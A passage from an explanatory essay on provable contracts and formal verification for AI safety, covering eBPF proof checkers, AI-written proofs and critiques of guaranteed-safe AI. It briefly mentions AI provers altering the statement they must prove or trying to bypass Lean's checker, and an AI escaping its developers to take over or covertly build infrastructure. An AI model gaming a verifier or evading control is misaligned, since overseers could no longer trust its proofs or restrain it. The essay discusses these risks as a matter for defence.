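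The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), a kernel extension, accepts a proof in such cases. The proof for this program has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. An earlier attempt to bring proof-carrying code to eBPF ended after its proofs turned out to be very large.

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. The checker accepted some kinds of proof step without checking them. One of its rules produced a false equation because it ignored that computer arithmetic wraps around, so that 64 × 2 is −128 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. Cai and colleagues used this flaw to forge a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any safety condition, so an attacker could use it to get an unsafe program past a check.

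Their replacement, Keel, has a specification in Lean, with a proof that it accepts a certificate only if the safety condition holds. A second proof shows that the C program accepts only what the specification accepts and never misuses memory. A third shows that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input.

In tests on 1,588 program files, kernels with Keel and with BCF's checker gave the same results, loading 1,226 files and rejecting 362. Keel rejected the forged proofs and processed 64 million mutated ones without crashing. Inside the kernel, where most certificates take 12 or 13 microseconds, it was 1.3 times as fast overall as BCF's checker, though it uses slightly more memory. The main drawback was the effort of building it, since Cai and colleagues needed 52,398 lines of proof to connect about 6,600 lines of C to the specification.

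Keel partly addresses the worry about faulty checkers, but its trusted base still includes the C compiler, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the kernel's analyser, which formulates the safety condition. As in 1996, the safety conditions concern the computer's memory.

### Can AI write the proofs?

Tegmark and Omohundro split creating proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and writing the proof. In 2023 they saw writing the code and the proof as the hardest. People had formally verified an entire operating system kernel, seL4, but only with "gargantuan effort". Tegmark and Omohundro suspected that automated theorem proving was about where other AI fields had been around 2014, just before machine learning transformed them.

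In 2025, a benchmark that Tegmark helped to create tested these two hard tasks together, calling the combination "vericoding". A language model received a formal specification and had to write a program and a proof that the program met it. The models succeeded on 27% of the problems in Lean, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 82% in Dafny. Dafny's automatic prover fills in much of the argument, while Lean requires the model to write out more of it. The 82% is less useful for a provable contract than it looks, because anyone relying on a Dafny proof has to trust a large automatic prover instead of a small checker.

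By late 2026, AI was helping with much larger proofs. Cai and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to develop Keel's proofs, including the 52,398 lines above and another 12,863 on its use of time and memory. People designed the system and worked out which theorems and lemmas to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues also mention that a language model helped develop a substantial proof that a compiler is correct.

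Another example is lean-zip, a compression library that AI proved correct in Lean. Its central theorem is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Later testing found bugs outside the verified part, in Lean's runtime system and in code for reading archives. These bugs didn't contradict the theorem, but a malicious file could still crash a user's program.

An AI that struggles to find a proof might also change the statement it has to prove. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out that a proof accepted by Lean is correct for the statement in the file, which may not be the statement people intended. Researchers now guard against this, as provable contracts do by design. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol has to prove a fixed statement, and automatic checks reject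 incomplete proofs, unauthorised axioms and attempts to bypass Lean's checker.

If people can state precisely what a program should do, AI can now supply much of the proof, even a very long one, so the hopes of 2023 look largely justified on this point. Speed doesn't seem to be a problem for simple rules either. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a permitted alternative to a refused call and proves that the rules allow it. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of a wrong value, such as an amount over budget, and typically took 2 milliseconds without using a language model. Nobody has yet shown that an agent can prove harder claims about its actions as quickly as it needs to act.

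### The cost of demanding proofs

A common objection is that requiring proofs would make AI uncompetitive, because developers who skip them could offer faster and more capable systems that customers would prefer. Omohundro replies that an AI that can't supply a proof should not act in dangerous settings. He and Tegmark would make proofs compulsory, much as regulatory approval is for new drugs, and they accept that this may be expensive. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when the world's annual output was about $105 trillion.

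Omohundro's reply works well if nobody can avoid the gate. If every DNA synthesiser requires a proof, an AI that can't provide one gains nothing by being faster. But a manufacturer or country that sells synthesisers without the gate may attract customers who find the gate inconvenient. Competition would then shift from AI companies to those who make and regulate synthesisers, and Omohundro doesn't address this in his reply.

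Checking proofs has added little overhead so far. Necula and Lee's filters were faster than the alternatives, and BCF's proofs let the kernel accept safe programs it would otherwise refuse. The large loss in Sankar and colleagues' second test came from a strict rule, not from the time taken to apply it. Provable contracts would face the same trade-off, as in the example of the drone with weak brakes.

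## Can a valid proof make a physical system safe?

A valid proof makes a physical system safe only if the proof's description of the world is accurate and its rule excludes the harm people care about. The drone with weak brakes hit the wall because the description was wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification as long as the world behaves like the model.

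Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, declined to co-author that paper. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people worked out directly which threats are real. Moving the problem can still be useful, since other people can check a written model for mistakes, but only if someone can write a reasonably accurate one.

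People can often prove safety properties of software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### Where the world model runs out

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that accurate models won't exist in time for the threats that matter most. His first example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified with a tool called PropCheck. They guaranteed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but the guarantee didn't cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software.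 On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Makers of driverless cars likewise use formal verification on parts of the onboard software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about a rough approximation of an AI system's behaviour, over short periods. The tools that now restrain AI agents partly fit Dickson's expectation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that only tools that check actions as they happen had reached production, and that their guarantees cover one or a few steps.

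Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict whether a new virus is harmful is to simulate the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal cell" of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as simple as the minimal cell and the cells didn't interact, simulating a body for one year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation.

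The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson's fourth limitation is that AI, even AGI, probably won't improve such models much until it is too late. AI has since become far better at writing proofs, as lean-zip and Claude's 123 libraries show, but those proofs are about code. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, is betting that AI can improve the models too. In the thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme, Nora Ammann (2026) aims to use AI for mathematical modelling as well as verification. She expects the gap between what AI produces and what people can verify to spread from software to science and engineering.

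### Bounds in place of simulations

Omohundro denies that proofs about physical systems require simulating them. "We're trying to put bounds on their possible behaviors", he wrote under *Provably Safe AI*, his 2024 list of projects with Ben Goldhaber. As with the drone's brakes, the proof uses ranges that contain the real values. Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to calculate with these ranges.

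Basic interval arithmetic can give much wider bounds than necessary. If x lies between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1 instead of at 0, because it treats the two x's as unrelated. Cutting the range into ten equal pieces and handling each separately narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. But with 20 variables, ten pieces each would make 10²⁰ combinations. Omohundro expects AI theorem provers to find much better bounds, and given their recent progress he may well be right.

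A bound must also be based on some fact about the world. The power of a drone's motors limits how fast it can accelerate, and a spring can't gain energy from nowhere. No known law similarly limits how much harm a molecule can do, so Omohundro's reply works much better for drones than for viruses.

In reply to Dickson, Omohundro also pointed to the world's five million bridges. Engineers follow design rules and know when those rules apply, so they don't have to simulate every atom, and the result often stands for a very long time. An AI could design a bridge and prove that it follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof. A commenter objected that the rules work because the engineers using them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agreed that current practice is unlikely to withstand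 powerful adversaries, and said that proofs would have to cover every attack open to a specified class of adversary. That answer is fair, but it means the good record of bridges is weak evidence for provable contracts, which have to work against an adversary.

The discussion then turned to the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which a container ship brought down in March 2024 after losing power, killing six people. A reader asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. A model at the level of basic physics would be impossibly large, while a circuit diagram leaves out the possibility that the power supply fails. Omohundro conceded that "in general, we can't prevent physical failures". Engineers can bound the probability of such failures, limit the damage, and make it harder for an attacker to cause them.

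This is a weaker guarantee than making harm impossible, and an adversary can make even the probabilities wrong. Suppose a ship has two generators that each fail on one voyage in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail on one voyage in a million. But someone who contaminates their shared fuel can stop both at once. Omohundro similarly warns that an engineer's calculations for a steel beam no longer hold if an attacker has tampered with the steel during manufacture.

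### Do narrower rules keep the promise?

One commenter thought Dickson had attacked a proposal that nobody had made, since proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. The commenter is right about such a machine, because an ordinary program can compare a sequence with a list, and proving that it does so correctly looks well within reach of today's AI. Omohundro also said in 2024 that judging which DNA sequences are safe was not the "low hanging fruit", and that he mainly wanted proofs for more mundane things, such as whether a computer has performed a calculation correctly or where a component came from.

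Tegmark and Omohundro promised more than that in their 2023 paper. In their bioterrorism case, the design software must prove that its products are safe for humans. Software could provably comply with a rule against known pathogens, but that rule would miss a newly designed virus. Requiring proof of safety for humans would stop the attack, but Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

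A synthesiser could instead make only sequences on an approved list. This would block the new virus, but it would also block every new vaccine until somebody approved it. Safety would then depend on that person's judgement.

The narrow rules for AI chips, such as location limits and remote shutdown, give up much less. Remote shutdown could help against many kinds of attack, including ones nobody has thought of, if the attacker's AI runs on those chips and somebody notices the attack in time.

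### Writing down what counts as harm

Harm can be hard to specify even when everything involved is software. A commenter who strongly supports proof-carrying code gave the example of a program that sends someone else's server a series of innocent-looking requests, which together trigger an unknown bug in its MySQL database. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but to prove that it never triggers a bug like this one, she would need a description of every server it might contact, including flaws that nobody has found.

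The best answer is to verify the server instead. Its owner can require that no private data leaves without authorisation, whatever messages arrive. This rule concerns only the server, so the owner can write it without knowing who might attack. Omohundro says he focuses on this kind of protection for infrastructure, and Anthropic's verified libraries are a step towards it. The same approach would not work against a biological virus, because nobody can replace the human immune system with a verified one.

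Under *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds suggested the exercise of writing a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt is an MIT biologist who works on spreading engineered genes through wild populations and on preventing pandemics. Such work can protect or endanger people depending on who learns the results and how they use them, which a sensor in the laboratory can't measure. Hatfield-Dodds therefore calls safety a property of the whole system, including its social surroundings. Omohundro's digital versions of existing biosafety rules would be much easier to write than this specification. They would enforce the rules more strictly but keep any gaps the rules have now.

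People might also ask an AI to translate a plain-language rule into a formal one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that these translations usually have valid syntax but often get the meaning wrong, so a system built on them could give false assurance.

### Row Hammer and the physics underneath

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) do not ask for provably safe AI. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the Row Hammer attack on computer memory as one reason. Someone could prove from the circuit diagram that a program can't change a certain memory cell, and the attack would change it anyway. A proof about how an AI will behave in the real world could fail in the same way, because people might be wrong about how the world works.

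Omohundro's proposal to model the physics of the memory chip is a partial answer, because a detailed enough model would include the effect of one cell on its neighbours, even if nobody had yet thought of using that effect in an attack. He also argues that the fundamental physics is already known, because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience.

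A commenter replied that nobody can derive a working model of everyday things from those theories without experiments. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and a person who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Another commenter thought this too pessimistic, because physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out and can do a more accurate calculation if they need to.

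The second commenter seems right about normal use, but Row Hammer exploits an effect that hardly matters until someone deliberately rewrites the same cells very many times. So a designer who leaves an effect out of the model has to show that it stays negligible even when an attacker is trying to make it matter. That might be feasible for a single memory chip, though nobody seems to have done it yet. MIRI's argument shows that such a proof could never be certain. The proof could still be valuable, because it would rule out the attacks the model covers, and attackers would have to look for an effect the model leaves out.

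### A bet on a lock

A mechanical lock is one of the simplest physical devices that has to withstand an adversary. Hatfield-Dodds called the unpickable lock on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would succeed in making one. Goldhaber accepted. He staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000, on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design that includes a proof against mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching locks exist.
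- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether the locks were ever produced, each man gives half his stake to a charity they agree on.

The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the lockpickers can study it beforehand. Hatfield-Dodds insisted on three locks because someone might bend a part a few hours into a challenge, and then even the key wouldn't work. Disputes go to a member of the team that runs LessWrong, who said he would probably defer to a majority vote of his colleagues.

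Two readers disagreed about whether the bettors should first define "picking". One wanted at least a rough definition, to settle whether an unusual custom-built device would count. The other replied that finding a definition without loopholes is a large part of the challenge, so an arbiter should judge the definition in the finished proof.

Omohundro declined to bet. He said that the projects should happen and that he saw no huge barriers to them, but that he was not predicting they would happen.

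Goldhaber later wrote that his probability of winning had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might achieve. At these stakes he breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, so by his estimate the bet was then at best about fair. It appears to still be open in early December 2026, with the first deadline on 31 December.

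If Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet because nobody made the locks, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible. It will be better evidence about how much work people have put into proofs for physical devices, which was also Goldhaber's reason for lowering his estimate.

### Outside the contracts, and in charge of them

Even a perfect contract protects only the system it is built into. Omohundro had already accepted that an AGI might secretly build its own infrastructure, and he suggests looking for it with networks of sensors. Each sensor would come with a proof that it transmits nothing unless it detects a specified situation, so rival countries might allow them on their territory under a treaty. He admits that he doesn't yet understand the dynamics very well. The sensors would also need a precise description of what a hidden AI looks like from outside, which is another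 specification that nobody has written.

Partial coverage can still help. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, suggests that protecting the power grid much better than ordinary threats would justify might make it harder for an AI that had escaped its developers to take over. This seems plausible if the AI still needs the grid or needs to attack it, but the protection would matter less if the AI had its own generators.

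The more widely the contracts apply, the more it matters who controls them. In the future Omohundro hopes for, all AIs run on a single proven infrastructure, which sets absolute limits on the world's total computing power and on what AIs can do. People are free to do anything that doesn't harm other people or the infrastructure. Anyone who could rewrite the top-level contract would then control every machine under it, and the checkers would enforce the new rules just as reliably even if a dictator wrote them.

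Omohundro proposes to keep choosing rules by procedures such as voting, and to formalise those procedures so that everyone can trust the machines to follow them. One candidate is quadratic voting, in which people can cast extra votes on an issue they care about, at a rising price. Proofs could make it much harder to rig the count, which would be an improvement, since hackers were still finding security flaws in American voting machines in 2024. But proofs can't determine who gets a vote, or what counts as harming the infrastructure. A commenter doubted that philosophers would understand human values in time for anyone to formalise them. Omohundro agreed that many philosophical questions remain, and would leave most of them until the infrastructure is secure.
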